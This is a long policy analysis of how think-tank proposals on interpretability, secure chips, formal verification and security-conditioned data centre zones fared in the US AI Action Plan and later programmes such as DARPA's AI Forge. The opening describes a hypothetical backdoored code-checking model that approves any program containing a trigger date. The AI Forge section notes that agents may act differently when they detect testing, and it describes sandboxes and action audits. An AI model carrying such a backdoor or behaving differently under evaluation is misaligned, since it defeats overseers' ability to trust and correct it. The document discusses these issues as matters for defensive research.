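Suppose a model that checks software for flaws has a back door that makes it approve any program containing a certain date. Ordinary tests would miss this unless one happened to include that date. A researcher studying the model's internal signals might notice one that responds to the date and is strong whenever the model approves a program. That could be a coincidence, so the researcher suppresses the signal and checks whether the model now rejects a faulty program it had approved. If it does, the signal helped cause the approval.

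DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the guide to the agency's new programme, stresses the same difference between correlation and cause. Many current methods show only that some feature mattered, but military users need to know which mechanism caused a decision and how that mechanism will behave under stress.

### The case for public money

IFP argued for more public spending on AI even though companies were already spending trillions of dollars on it worldwide. It said that companies concentrate on commercial uses and neglect robustness, interpretability, verification and security, although the public has a strong interest in all four. Federal money had redirected research before, for example on the early internet and on solar and wind energy.

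IFP expected more reliable American models to become the world's preferred choice. If so, companies already have a reason to pay for the research themselves, which weakens IFP's case for public money. That case is stronger for research whose benefits customers can't see or competitors would share. For instance, a method for inspecting an adversary's model has great value to the government but little to a company selling chatbots.

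CNAS (2025) similarly asked the government to prioritize research that companies lack a commercial incentive to do or publish, and to fund high-risk projects on robustness and interpretability. The Federation of American Scientists proposed a national initiative on explainability, a closely related field that aims to give people understandable reasons for a model's output. It also wanted research on AI assurance and security to be a priority in both the action plan and a separate national plan for AI research.

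### A Human Genome Project for AI

IFP proposed an interpretability programme comparable in ambition to the Human Genome Project, which took 13 years and cost about $3 billion. Researchers would systematically map how today's models process information to produce particular abilities. IFP thought that the field might be close to important theoretical breakthroughs but that existing grant programmes were too modest for the task.

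The comparison with the genome project is more useful for scale than for method. That project had a clear endpoint, a complete sequence, but interpretability researchers have not agreed on what a fully understood model would be. IFP partly addressed this by proposing that defence and intelligence agencies write "target product profiles" describing the kinds of interpretability they need.

IFP suggested prizes for results, as it did for open models, with different tiers for different parts of the problem, such as finding the circuits inside a model that perform a task. The government could also use challenge-based acquisition, in which an agency describes a problem, has competitors demonstrate solutions and buys what works.

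An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet. For example, the Defense Department might promise to buy 1,000 licences at $50,000 each for a tool that finds 95% of the back doors its testers plant in models. A start-up could show investors that a successful tool would bring in $50 million, and the government would pay nothing if nobody succeeded.

All these methods need a testable target, and a badly chosen one can mislead. A tool might find nearly every back door the testers planted and still miss one designed by a foreign intelligence service. Prizes and purchase commitments also require researchers to cover their own costs until they succeed, which is easier for a company than for a university laboratory.

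### Chips and servers that resist tampering

Software protections can fail if an attacker gets hold of the machine. The attacker might open a chip to read its secrets, or infer them from the electromagnetic signals it gives off (a side-channel attack). Location checks on exported chips have the same weakness because they rely on a secret key.

Confidential computing is a partial defence. It protects data and model weights while a chip is working on them, so that even the machine's operator should not be able to read them. IFP noted that Nvidia's latest products offered this for a whole rack of servers, but said the technology wasn't robust enough to protect the much larger clusters that run advanced AI.

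IFP wanted DARPA or the Microelectronics Commons, a Defense Department programme, to offer a prize for chip enclosures that resist tampering or respond to it, for example by erasing the chip's keys when someone forces the enclosure open. The chips would have to run at nearly full speed inside the enclosure. Industry could pay part of the prize.

Two other requests were meant to spread the solutions. The National Semiconductor Technology Center, a publicly subsidized consortium, would help its members agree on fixes and make the relevant intellectual property widely available. NIST would collect existing hardware security standards and identify where they fall short for AI chips and servers. IFP also wanted a highly secure pilot data centre where the Defense Department could test such protections.

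### Proving that software is correct

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what it should do. For example, a program that controls a gas valve might be required never to open it while the pressure is above a limit. Engineers can test thousands of situations and still miss the one where the program fails, but a proof covers every situation the specification describes.

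IFP wrote that proving code meets its specification shows the code to be "bug-free", which is too strong because the specification itself can be wrong. If it contains the wrong pressure limit, for example, a program proven to meet it will obey that wrong limit.

The main obstacle to formal verification has been the labour it takes. IFP gave the example of seL4, a small operating-system core that took five years to verify. IFP expected AI to do much of this work and cited DeepSeek Prover V1.5, a Chinese model that had more than doubled earlier systems' success rates on mathematical benchmarks. Writing proofs is an unusually safe task to give to AI because a computer can check every step and reject a mistaken proof.

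IFP wanted the Defense Department, DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) to launch a joint grand challenge. It would fund datasets that match old code and its documentation with specifications and proofs, methods for verifying existing systems without rebuilding them, and trials in defence and critical infrastructure. If this worked, operators could eliminate whole classes of flaws instead of finding and patching them one by one.

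AI has become much better at writing proofs since March 2025. But much old software has no formal specification, so someone still has to work out what it was supposed to do. The datasets IFP asked for would help with that and may now be the most valuable part of the proposal.

### What the plan adopted

The plan concedes that developers often can't explain why a model produced a specific output, and that this makes AI hard to use where lives are at stake. Its three actions, in the text that AGORA reproduces, are a DARPA-led programme with CAISI and NSF, priority in the forthcoming national research plan, and a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, "use control" and security flaws.

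| Request | The plan's wording | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Start an interpretability programme on the scale of the Human Genome Project | "Launch a technology development program"; no scale or budget | Weakened |
| Use prizes and purchase commitments | Nothing | Absent |
| Start a national explainability initiative | A DARPA-led programme that includes interpretability | Weakened |
| Give AI assurance and security priority in the national research plan | "Prioritize fundamental advancements" in interpretability, control and robustness | Adopted |
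| Offer a prize for tamper-resistant chips and servers | Nothing | Absent |
| Fill gaps in hardware security standards | Standards for high-security data centres only | Weakened |
| Launch a grand challenge on formal verification | Nothing | Absent |

"Control" means keeping an AI system within the limits people set, and "robustness" means that the system keeps working when someone tries to fool or corrupt it. Both go beyond IFP's interpretability proposal, so the plan covered more of the science of AI models than IFP did, but much less of the hardware and software around them.

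The grade for the interpretability programme depends on how much weight funding is given. The plan directs the kind of research IFP wanted, through the defence agencies IFP suggested, but a programme on the scale of the Human Genome Project needs a comparable budget. Americans for Responsible Innovation described the passage as a call for "major investment", which is a generous reading because the passage gives no figure.

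The government may fund work on a subject even where a grade is absent. IFP noted that a DARPA office was already working on several projects relevant to hardware security. NIST has also done part of what IFP wanted on standards. According to the Wilson Center, NIST published a first draft of SP 800-239, which analyses threats and security gaps in the computing environments of AI data centres.

### AI Forge

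DARPA's AI Forge programme began with a workshop in January 2026 for eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. In June, DARPA published 15 research challenges based partly on their discussions. Its guide quotes the plan's instruction in a footnote and mentions conversations with the people who wrote the plan, so the programme's link to the plan is unusually clear.

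The guide makes nearly the same economic argument as IFP, that the problems remain underfunded because they lack an immediate commercial payoff. Matthew Marge, who manages the programme, made the point more bluntly in a slide for a conference talk: "The market will not solve this organically" (Marge 2026, *Frontier AI for National Security*).

Several of the challenges address problems that more funding alone wouldn't solve. One challenge is to generate explanations automatically, because experts can't study every large model by hand. DARPA warns that automation could produce fluent explanations that don't match what the model did, which would be worse than having none. Another is to design tests that predict how an AI agent will behave in real use, since a capable agent may detect it is being tested and act differently.

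The challenges on control assume that an agent may not be trustworthy. Researchers are to build "sandboxes", enclosed environments that limit what an agent can do and what information it can reach. Having a human or an automated system check every action would be too slow, so one option is to require approval only for high-stakes actions and audit a sample of the rest. DARPA wants the sandboxes to be "provably secure", which incorporates a small part of IFP's formal verification agenda.

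Universities carry out the research. Marge (2026) invited them, in *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, to propose projects lasting up to a year and costing between $750,000 and $3 million or more. DARPA's *AI Forge* page reports nearly 130 responses. First-round projects were limited to $1.5 million each, according to *About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, which runs the programme's online platform. Computing costs are separate, and the programme is to give researchers access to frontier models and large-scale computing.

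At that limit, one project for each of the 15 challenges would cost $22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the Human Genome Project. DARPA could fund several projects per challenge and repeat the process about every six months, but it would need many rounds to reach the scale IFP had in mind.

AI Forge's funding method also differs from IFP's. It chooses teams after a "Pitch Day" and pays them for a year's work, which resembles a fast grant more than a prize. This is probably sensible for universities, few of which could risk $1 million on the chance of winning a prize. Teams are expected to release their results under permissive open-source licences. That fits IFP's argument about public value, though foreign governments will be able to use the results too.

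The eligibility rules may shut out some good researchers. Only US citizens and permanent residents can lead a project, though someone on an H-1B work visa can take part. IFP had pointed out that most AI researchers with doctorates in the United States were born abroad. Many have since become citizens or permanent residents, so the rule excludes far fewer than IFP's point suggests. It probably affects younger researchers most. The national laboratories can't take part.

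GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. In a later page, *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, it set out nine challenges for a second round and promised a new schedule for 23 October. The challenges include a new area, AI assurance, and one on controlling AI systems that do research and development on their own. Revising the list this quickly is sensible because the field moves fast, but a year-long project may finish after DARPA has changed its questions twice.

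There is less to report on the hackathon. The Wilson Center's account of the plan's first year does not mention one.

### The national research plan

The national research plan is supposed to guide federal spending on AI research for three to five years and would replace the Biden administration's 2023 version. OSTP took comments on it from 29 April to 29 May 2025, according to NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025), so the work was under way before the action plan came out.

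OSTP does not seem to have published it. The White House's list of the office's releases from late May to the end of October 2026 includes nothing of that name. A staff shortage is not an obvious explanation, because the House Science Committee (2026) reported an estimated 33 full-time positions at OSTP in 2026, up from 24 the year before, on an unchanged budget.

Other documents have partly taken its place. Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025) reported that the White House sent agencies a memo in September 2025 on research priorities for the 2027 budget. The memo put AI and quantum computing at the top, and MeriTalk reported that the AI research was to include interpretability and security. The White House's August 2026 list of critical technologies included "interpretability and control" and "adversarial robustness and AI security". The Next Web's *White House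 tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* (2026) noted that OSTP still had to produce a more detailed AI strategy.

These documents show that interpretability remained a priority, but they can't replace a research plan. An agency that sees it in a long list of priorities still doesn't know how much to spend on it, which questions to fund or what other agencies are doing.

### Money for the science agencies

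The plan assigned much of this research to agencies whose budgets the administration wanted to reduce. For the 2026 fiscal year, the administration asked Congress to cut the budget of NSF, DARPA's main partner in AI Forge, by more than half. Congress rejected most of the cut.

GovCIO Media's *White House Lays Out ‘Golden Age’ AI Vision for American Science* reported that Democrats at a congressional hearing questioned the administration's handling of NSF and asked whether new review rules would increase political influence over grants. OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, defended the changes, arguing that traditional peer review can discourage ambitious proposals. He also said that NIST's work on evaluating AI would benefit from more resources, because AI experts are hard to recruit into government.

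The administration's best reply is that it tried to protect AI from the cuts. Americans for Responsible Innovation noted in June 2025 that the president's budget proposal maintained funding for AI research. In July 2026, the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* described new funding commitments from more than 15 agencies. But the Genesis Mission is an effort to use AI for science, and a laboratory can use a model to find a new material without learning anything about how the model found it.

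Cuts to other federal science grants can also hurt interpretability research, even if the AI budget is protected. The field draws on mathematics, statistics and neuroscience, and its future researchers are doctoral students who need about five years of support. AI Forge can pay a student for one of those years. A university that loses its other federal grants may not be able to pay for the other four.

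## Data centre zones with security conditions

IFP thought that the companies building AI data centres were spending too little on security. It proposed "Special Compute Zones", where the government would speed up permits and access to electricity for very large data centres if companies accepted security strong enough to resist foreign states. The AI Action Plan and an executive order signed the same day offered companies much of this help without requiring that security.

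### The bargain

The zones would be for clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. IFP pointed out that companies can put training clusters wherever there is power. The government could therefore choose places where building is quick, such as federal land with limited local control or retired coal plants that already have grid connections. Building in a few regions would reduce the number of parties that have to agree and let companies share the cost of new energy infrastructure.

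The government would contribute three things:

- faster environmental approval, using emergency and national security provisions in existing laws;
- priority for scarce equipment such as gas turbines and transformers, under the Defense Production Act;
- help with financing new kinds of power plant.

In return, AI and computing companies would make security commitments. For the most advanced sites, IFP wanted to adapt existing federal standards, including those for defence contractors and for cloud services that hold sensitive government data. It didn't think these standards were enough to stop the most sophisticated attackers, so officials would also help companies with security design, staff screening, monitoring and penetration testing, in which authorised testers try to break in.

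### Why companies spend too little on security

IFP described the problem as a market failure. Leading developers take the risk of theft seriously, but they are racing each other, and a developer that pays for protection against state-backed hackers may fall behind.

Suppose two developers each need 24 months to build a data centre and train their next model in it. Strong security adds three months, and federal help with permits and power saves nine.

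| Where a company builds | Security | Months until the model is ready |
|---|---|---|
| Outside a zone | Ordinary | 24 |
| Outside a zone | Strong | 27 |
| In a zone | Strong | 18 |
| Anywhere, if federal help has no conditions | Ordinary | 15 |

Without zones, a developer that pays for strong security finishes three months after a rival that doesn't. Each might be willing to pay if the other did, but neither can count on that. With zones, a developer that accepts strong security finishes six months ahead of a rival that stays outside. As the last row shows, the help has to be conditional on strong security. If every company gets faster permits anyway, a developer with strong security again finishes three months after a rival without it.

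The bargain would affect only companies that need the help, since a company with a private site and enough power could stay outside it. A secure site also protects only the copy of the model inside it. Developers usually copy a finished model to other data centres to serve customers, and a thief could try one of those instead. IFP wanted commitments from AI developers as well as data centre operators, so the terms could have covered the other copies, but IFP did not say whether they would.

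### FAI's version

FAI filed its submission a day before IFP did and used the same name and minimum size for the zones, so the idea was evidently already circulating among think tanks.

FAI wanted a new executive order to create the zones and replace Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), which Biden signed six days before leaving office. The new order would drop Biden's requirements on clean energy and carbon capture, and its zones would be on federal land, for clusters of 5 gigawatts or more. IFP's zones could also include private land.

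FAI did not ask companies for security commitments in return. It wanted an "analogous" order with those changes, which might have kept any security terms in Biden's order, but FAI did not mention them. Separately, it proposed that the president use emergency powers to speed up construction of secure data centres for the Defense Department.

FAI also proposed broader environmental exemptions for builders than IFP did. IFP cited national security or emergency provisions in two laws, one on environmental reviews and the other on endangered species. FAI added the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act.

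### A pilot at Security Level 4

IFP also wanted the Defense Department to build and operate a pilot AI data centre at "Security Level 4" (SL-4), a term from a framework for protecting model weights by the research organization RAND. As IFP summarized it, an SL-4 site can defend against routine attacks from top-tier cyber adversaries, such as the hacking units of a major power. This standard does not cover an all-out effort by such a unit against one especially valuable target. According to IFP, no AI training data centre had reached SL-4 in March 2025, though one probably could within a few years.

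The government already had data centres for classified work, but IFP did not think companies could simply copy them. Classified centres are designed primarily for confidentiality and don't have to deliver the performance and scale that frontier AI needs. Commercial AI centres are built for performance, with dense racks of chips, very fast networks and huge cooling systems. The pilot would test access controls and monitoring and run simulated attacks on a working AI cluster. The department could also use the cluster for its own AI projects.

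The pilot would also have made the zones more practical, because it is hard to require companies to reach a level of security that nobody has yet achieved, or to estimate what it would cost.

### What the plan adopted

The plan's permitting section, as AGORA reproduces it, closely matches IFP's submission on environmental reviews. The National Environmental Policy Act makes agencies study the effects of projects they approve or fund. A "categorical exclusion" exempts types of work that normally have no significant effect. Both documents call for new exclusions for data centres and suggest that agencies adopt exclusions other agencies already have.

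The Action Plan's section on faster permits has "while Guaranteeing Security" in its title, but its security measures mostly concern equipment. Agencies are to keep foreign adversaries' technology out of AI data centres and the energy and telecommunications systems that support them. This could keep out a Chinese-made network switch with a back door, but it wouldn't stop an employee from copying a model's weights.

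A separate passage comes closer to IFP's concern. It calls for the Defense Department, Homeland Security, CAISI and intelligence agencies to work with leading developers to protect their innovations from hackers and insiders. Companies don't have to take part, and the passage isn't connected to permits or land. The plan does seek one commitment from private operators, an agreement to give the Defense Department priority access to computing power in a national emergency.

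| Request | The plan's wording | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Use federal land for large AI clusters | "Make Federal lands available for data center construction" | Adopted |
| Create zones for clusters of 5 gigawatts or more | "Identify sites suited to large-scale development"; no zones or minimum size | Weakened |
| Exempt low-impact work from full environmental review | "Establish new Categorical Exclusions" | Adopted |
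| Use national security exemptions from environmental laws | "Streamlining or reducing regulations" | Weakened |
| Give data centres priority for turbines and transformers | Nothing | Absent |
| Finance new kinds of power plant | "Embrace new energy generation sources"; no finance | Weakened |
| Appoint an official to lead the data centre effort | Nothing | Absent |
| Require security commitments in return for federal help | Nothing | Absent |
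| Help companies directly with security | "Collaborate with leading American AI developers" | Weakened |
| Build a pilot data centre at SL-4 | "Create new technical standards for high-security AI data centers"; no pilot | Weakened |
| Speed up secure data centres for the Defense Department | "Advance agency adoption of classified compute environments" | Weakened |

The ban on adversaries' equipment would apply whether or not a company received federal help, so it isn't a condition of that help. Someone who still counts the ban as a security commitment could grade that request as weakened.

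For the data centres that military and intelligence agencies use, the plan sets a higher security goal than IFP's pilot. They must resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors".

Executive Order 14318, on data centre permits, gave this section of the plan some legal force. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), it revoked Biden's order and told the Commerce Department to arrange loans, grants and tax incentives for qualifying projects. A data centre can qualify if it adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand, one-fiftieth the size that IFP and FAI had in mind. This spreads the benefits much more widely, but also gives companies less reason to accept demanding conditions in a special zone, since they can get help outside one.

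### Ball's objections

Dean Ball, the plan's main drafter, discussed federal land with an interviewer from IFP in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan* in September 2025, soon after leaving the White House. He was more comfortable with IFP's version than with other proposals for federal land, and accepted that cybersecurity guarantees were "a real thing". But he wanted to "turn down the volume" on federal land for three reasons.

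He did not think land was the "rate-limiter". He is probably right, since there is plenty of private land, but IFP never claimed that land was scarce. In a note added to the interview, IFP's editor replied that the advantage of federal land is that a single authority handles siting, permits and other approvals. That could save time even where private land is cheap. It does not help much with other bottlenecks, such as a shortage of turbines, which is why IFP also wanted to use the Defense Production Act.

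Ball's second objection was that being the landlord would give the government power over developers. He argued that a security condition would be "just text on a lease", which officials could change however they wanted. An administration might start with cybersecurity and later demand that a developer change how its models answer political questions. The plan gives some reason to worry about this, because it uses federal purchasing to influence what language models say.

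A signed lease offers some protection, since one party can't normally rewrite it alone. But a company that has spent billions on a site can't easily move, so it would have little bargaining power whenever it needed a renewal, an expansion or another permit. Congress could limit the conditions to security, but the terms would still have to change as attackers improved, and a clause flexible enough to allow that could also be used to make the demands Ball feared.

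This is a good objection to open-ended conditions. It is less persuasive against security conditions as such, because the government already imposes them on defence contractors. The landlord's continuing power also makes the bargain enforceable. A faster permit no longer benefits a company after construction, so the government would need another way to make the company keep its promises.

Ball's third concern was political: he expected opposition to AI to show up mainly as local resistance to data centres, and thought that using public land would make people feel they were sacrificing something for "distant billionaires in California". Events have partly supported him. ConstructConnect's *Project Spotlight* mentioned a bill in Congress that would ban data centres on federal land, although it had little chance of becoming law. Using private land doesn't avoid the problem, since the article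 also reported audits or construction moratoriums in states such as Texas and New York.

Ball had doubts about government security standards too. He had heard people say that private data centres might be more secure than classified ones, because official standards go out of date and compliance becomes box-ticking. If they are right, there is less reason to use the existing standards IFP lists and more reason to run a pilot, in which the Defense Department could test whether new measures work.

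### Federal sites and faster permits

NOTUS's *Trump Administration Announces Another Data Center on Federal Land* described building data centres on federal sites as a main goal of the Trump administration's effort to speed up AI.

In July 2025, the Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* named four sites to offer to private developers: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. A fifth site, the former uranium plant at Portsmouth in Ohio, later became the largest project.

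| Project | Planned size | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | 10 gigawatts | Partnership announced in March 2026; in the FAST-41 permitting process since June |
| Paducah, Kentucky | 1.8 gigawatts | Developers chosen by July 2026; completion expected in 2031 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | 1 gigawatt | Company chosen in July 2026 to negotiate a lease |
| QTS Richmond, Virginia (company campus) | Two more buildings | In FAST-41; construction expected to begin by January 2028 |

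Only Portsmouth reaches the 5 gigawatts that IFP and FAI proposed. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) said SB Energy, a SoftBank company, planned to build 10 gigawatts of new generation there, including 9.2 gigawatts from natural gas. The site combines federal land with nearby private land, so it looks more like IFP's flexible zones than FAI's federal ones.

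FAST-41 puts a project's full permitting timetable on a public dashboard, which makes delays easier to see, as the Permitting Council's *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026) explained. The project must still comply with environmental law. QTS Richmond was the first data centre in the process. The Permitting Dashboard listed four reviews for it, none of them complete, with an estimated finish in June 2027. QTS did not need federal land to get this help, which supports Ball's view that land matters less than permits.

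The government has asked developers for public benefits in return for using federal sites, but mainly on electricity. At Paducah, the developers plan 2 gigawatts of gas generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of battery storage, more than the campus needs, and would supply the surplus to the regional grid. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) linked this to the president's Ratepayer Protection Pledge. At Savannah River, on-site generation is meant to spare existing customers the cost. The administration gave electricity bills, which voters notice more, priority over preventing model theft.

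Security has had a smaller role. IFP's editor pointed out in Statecraft that the September 2025 request for proposals at Idaho required a security plan. The American Nuclear Society's *DOE seeks proposals for AI data centers at Paducah* reported that the criteria there were technological readiness, finances and plans for obtaining permits. The Energy Department's announcement of the winners did not mention protecting models. NNSA (2026), the nuclear weapons agency that runs the Savannah River competition, said any lease would depend on safety and security evaluations.

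These requirements could be strict or trivial. A security plan might cover only fences and guards, which a nuclear site needs anyway, or it might include defences against a foreign intelligence service trying to steal model weights. Without a common standard, each site's officials have to decide what is adequate.

### The draft security standard

The government has begun work on such a standard with SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft that NIST and CAISI published in July 2026. The draft cites the plan's call for standards. It compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance, and looks for gaps.

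One gap is in firmware, the software built into components such as chips and network cards. It runs below the operating system, so an attacker who corrupts it can get around many ordinary defences and remain after someone reinstalls all the other software. Several parties also share one building without fully trusting each other. The developer wants to protect its weights, customers want to protect their data, and the operator has to protect the building's systems from both, so a security agreement with only one of them would leave gaps.

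As a simple remedy, Guo and Tomlinson suggest that high-security centres could limit how fast data leaves. If a model's weights take up one terabyte, a thief could send them out in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. At 10 megabits per second, the transfer would take about nine days, giving the operator far more time to notice. Such a limit would be easier to accept at a training site than at one that sends data to millions of users.

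The draft covers only the computing environment. NIST left the building, power and cooling systems, supply chain and staff to a related project, although spies could use any of them to get in. The public comment period closed on 25 September 2026, and the authors describe their analysis as groundwork for later guidelines.

Even when finished, NIST's guidelines may not bind the data centres that matter most. Private companies can ignore them. They also don't apply to national security systems, for which the plan called for standards, unless the officials responsible for those systems approve. The Wilson Center reported that a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, had directed agencies to prepare a roadmap for high-security computing and form security partnerships with companies. It also found that NNSA had opened a cloud system for classified data, which fits the plan's call for classified computing.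 Its audit does not mention a pilot like the one IFP wanted.

Other organizations are working on parts of the problem. The agenda for a July workshop held by NIST (2026) included talks on a RAND standard for Security Level 3, one level below IFP's pilot, and on a set of Level 5 requirements for protecting frontier AI from foreign states. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommended starting from NIST's existing controls for high-impact systems and adding what AI chips and their networks need. It also found that standards for unclassified data centres rarely do enough about side-channel attacks that use the signals equipment gives off. The paper addressed the security of commercial data centres, which the foundation's 2025 submission had not made a condition of the zones.

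The government could answer part of Ball's objection to leases by requiring tenants to meet a published standard, which would leave each administration less room to invent its own terms. But agencies are already choosing developers and may sign the leases before the standard is ready.

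## How far the submissions shaped the plan

IFP and the plan both call for new exemptions from full environmental review for data centres. IFP may have persuaded the drafters, or the drafters may have heard the idea from someone else or held it already. Because the plan credits nobody, judging whether a submission made a difference requires looking at the circumstances of each match.

### Five tests

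1. Timing: the submission has to reach the drafters before they write the passage. It counts for less if they had published the same idea earlier.
2. Distinctive wording: an unusual phrase, number or mistake in both documents suggests copying. Common terms don't.
3. Other requests: if forty groups asked for something, no single group can take the credit, although the forty together may have been more persuasive than one.
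4. Access: a submitter who knows the drafters has a better chance of a hearing. But that submitter can also make the case in conversation, and the formal submission may then add nothing.
5. Earlier government action: if an agency was already doing what a submission asked for, the plan may only record it.

Wording is the easiest of these to misread. IFP's submission cited the Vesuvius Challenge, in which AI read carbonized scrolls, and the plan's opening also mentions ancient scrolls once thought unreadable. But the White House could have known about the scrolls without IFP. Dean Ball, the plan's main drafter, said in a discussion of the passage on the podcast *Scaling Laws* that the person who had read the scrolls worked for the Trump administration (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025).

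### Ball's route to the White House

Ball got the job without applying. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, an August 2025 interview, he said he published an essay of policy proposals a week or two after the November 2024 election. The essay, Hyperdimensional's *Here's what I think we should do*, came out more than two months before the government asked the public for ideas. People about to join the administration contacted him, and he eventually talked to Michael Kratsios, the future director of OSTP, who offered him a post.

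Before he joined the government, Ball was a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center and, according to the Federation of American Scientists' profile *Dean Ball*, a nonresident senior fellow at FAI. Dille reported in MeriTalk that Ball started at OSTP in mid-April 2025, about a month after the comment period closed, and left on 11 August. FAI announced his return the same day in *Dean Ball to join FAI as Senior Fellow* (2025).

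In June 2026, Dean Ball told a reporter that he was moving again, this time to OpenAI. According to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026), he would lead a new team called Strategic Futures, working on the company's frontier AI policy and internal governance.

The plan's main drafter held fellowships at FAI, one of the think tanks that filed a submission, both before and after he wrote the plan. That gave FAI unusually good access, though Dille described the first fellowship as short.

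### From draft to publication

OSTP got the task of writing the plan within days of the inauguration. Ball told Statecraft that he "held the pen" for most of the process and that by late April the draft was about 75% similar to the published version. He had been in the job for perhaps two weeks by then, and could work that fast because, by his account, he had done most of the research before he joined.

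Persuading agencies took the next two and a half months. In a normal review, every agency with an interest in a policy comments on all of it. Ball instead sent each agency only the groups of recommendations that mentioned it, along with their introductory paragraphs. An agency mentioned once in a group of five recommendations still saw all five. The Commerce Department, which the plan mentions throughout, saw nearly everything.

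Ball compared this to running 20 or even 40 small reviews in parallel. Offices inside the White House saw the full text about a month before publication. Agencies got it only at the last minute and had to approve only their own parts. He also used AI to simulate agencies' objections so he could prepare for them.

He worked this way partly because a document that fewer people have seen is less likely to leak. He also told The Cognitive Revolution that under a full review "a lot of cool ideas might have gotten squashed". The plan could skip the usual review because it only makes recommendations. The three executive orders that came with it were reviewed as normal.

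This process favoured ideas that were ready by April. A think tank that had a good idea in June needed an official willing to reopen a section that agencies had already agreed to. Ball concluded that the White House was a poor place to develop policy, and said people who go to work there "have to come in with ideas fully baked." He sometimes had 20 minutes or an hour to decide a complicated question.

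### What Ball said about the comments

In his Hyperdimensional post on the day the plan came out, Ball thanked the thousands of people who had commented and called their input "essential". He was more specific after he left, telling Statecraft that many of the comments were very helpful and a small number were extremely useful. His example was a set of detailed proposals on power for data centres, which helped him learn the subject quickly.

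Other comments raised subjects he would never have thought of, such as what AI means for dairy farmers. He wanted to write a section on agriculture but didn't find enough proposals he felt sure about. He also met hundreds of people, possibly more than a thousand, while working on the plan, so a group's best argument may have reached him in a meeting. Frazier and colleagues recorded him saying that the drafters turned down "a lot of great ideas" from the comments to keep the plan short and focused.

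Statecraft's interviewer works at IFP and had played on the same trivia team as Ball. The two had also talked a few weeks after Ball started at OSTP. Ball had little reason to tell a friend that the comments were a waste of time. His account also covers mainly his own work. The plan's official authors are Kratsios, David Sacks (then the president's AI adviser) and Marco Rubio (then acting national security adviser). They and their staff may have read submissions that Ball did not.

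### The tests applied to location checks

FAI asked for a study of whether the government could verify the location of exported chips, and the plan tells agencies to explore the idea. This is one of the closest matches between a submission and the plan.

FAI filed its submission on 14 March, about six weeks before the draft took shape, which was early enough to influence it. Ball had not proposed location checks in his post-election essay, which only recommended keeping the existing controls on chips and chip-making equipment. But the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) had published a report on location checks the year before, so the drafters could have known about the idea without reading any submission.

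The plan's wording doesn't show that FAI influenced it. FAI wanted "delay-based" verification and a central registry of exported chips, and neither appears in the plan. The plan and FAI's submission both use the phrase "location verification", but it was already in the title of the IAPS report.

IAPS, IFP and the CAIS Action Fund also asked for some form of location check, and IFP listed geolocation among the main themes of the comments on export controls. The plan's drafters very likely saw the idea, but FAI can't take sole credit for it.

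FAI had access to Ball through his fellowship, and IFP through his friendship with at least one member of its staff. Either could have explained location checks to him in conversation. He probably would have needed the explanation, because he told Statecraft he wasn't technical enough to know what was feasible.

The administration does not seem to have been working on location checks before July, but members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act in May. Ball has not said when the passage entered the plan. If it was among the quarter of the text that changed after April, the bill may have prompted it.

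Outside advocates probably got location checks into the plan. The main drafter hadn't proposed them, couldn't judge them himself and had heard about them from several sources. But the credit belongs to a group of researchers who had worked on the idea for at least a year. If FAI had left location checks out of its submission, the plan would probably still contain the same sentence on them.

### The case for shared outlook

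Many of the other matches look more like agreement than persuasion. Ball's essay already contained much of what FAI asked for four months later:

| Ball's essay, November 2024 | FAI's submission, March 2025 | The plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep AISI inside NIST, with a narrow mission | Support AISI and have it test foreign models | CAISI leads tests for national security risks |
| Help create a largely private "AI evaluation ecosystem" | Develop benchmarks with industry | A section on building "an AI evaluations ecosystem" |
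| Build automated laboratories, starting with materials science | Build robotic laboratories to test new materials | Invest in automated laboratories |
| Replace NIST's broad risk framework with a focused one | Separate catastrophic risks from "AI ethics" | Remove diversity, misinformation and climate change from the framework |
| Keep the reporting duties in Biden's order | Bring them back in modified form | Nothing |

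The closest match in wording is the second row, which is with Ball's own essay. The plan's section on open models has a similar echo, saying they have "geostrategic value". In Hyperdimensional's *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*, also from November 2024, Ball mentioned an article he had co-written on the "geostrategic value of open-source AI". The same post quotes "my friend Sam Hammond", of FAI, on how the two parties differ. Ball and FAI had been reading and quoting each other before the government asked for comments.

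On this view, the administration set its policy through hiring. It hired someone who already agreed with FAI about testing, open models and automated laboratories, which made FAI's submission on those points largely unnecessary. Ball's remark that people need to arrive with finished ideas supports this view, as does the speed of the first draft.

### The case against

The plan left out the reporting duties in the last row of the table, although Ball and FAI both wanted the government to keep them and a new executive order could have done so without Congress. Shared outlook doesn't explain the omission, and having a well-placed ally was not enough to prevent it. Ball later told Frazier and colleagues that the plan contained everything he had deeply cared about and pushed for, so he had presumably stopped pushing for the reporting duties.

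Something similar happened with IFP's proposal for data centre zones. Ball knew the colleague behind it but disagreed with its security conditions, and the plan left those conditions out.

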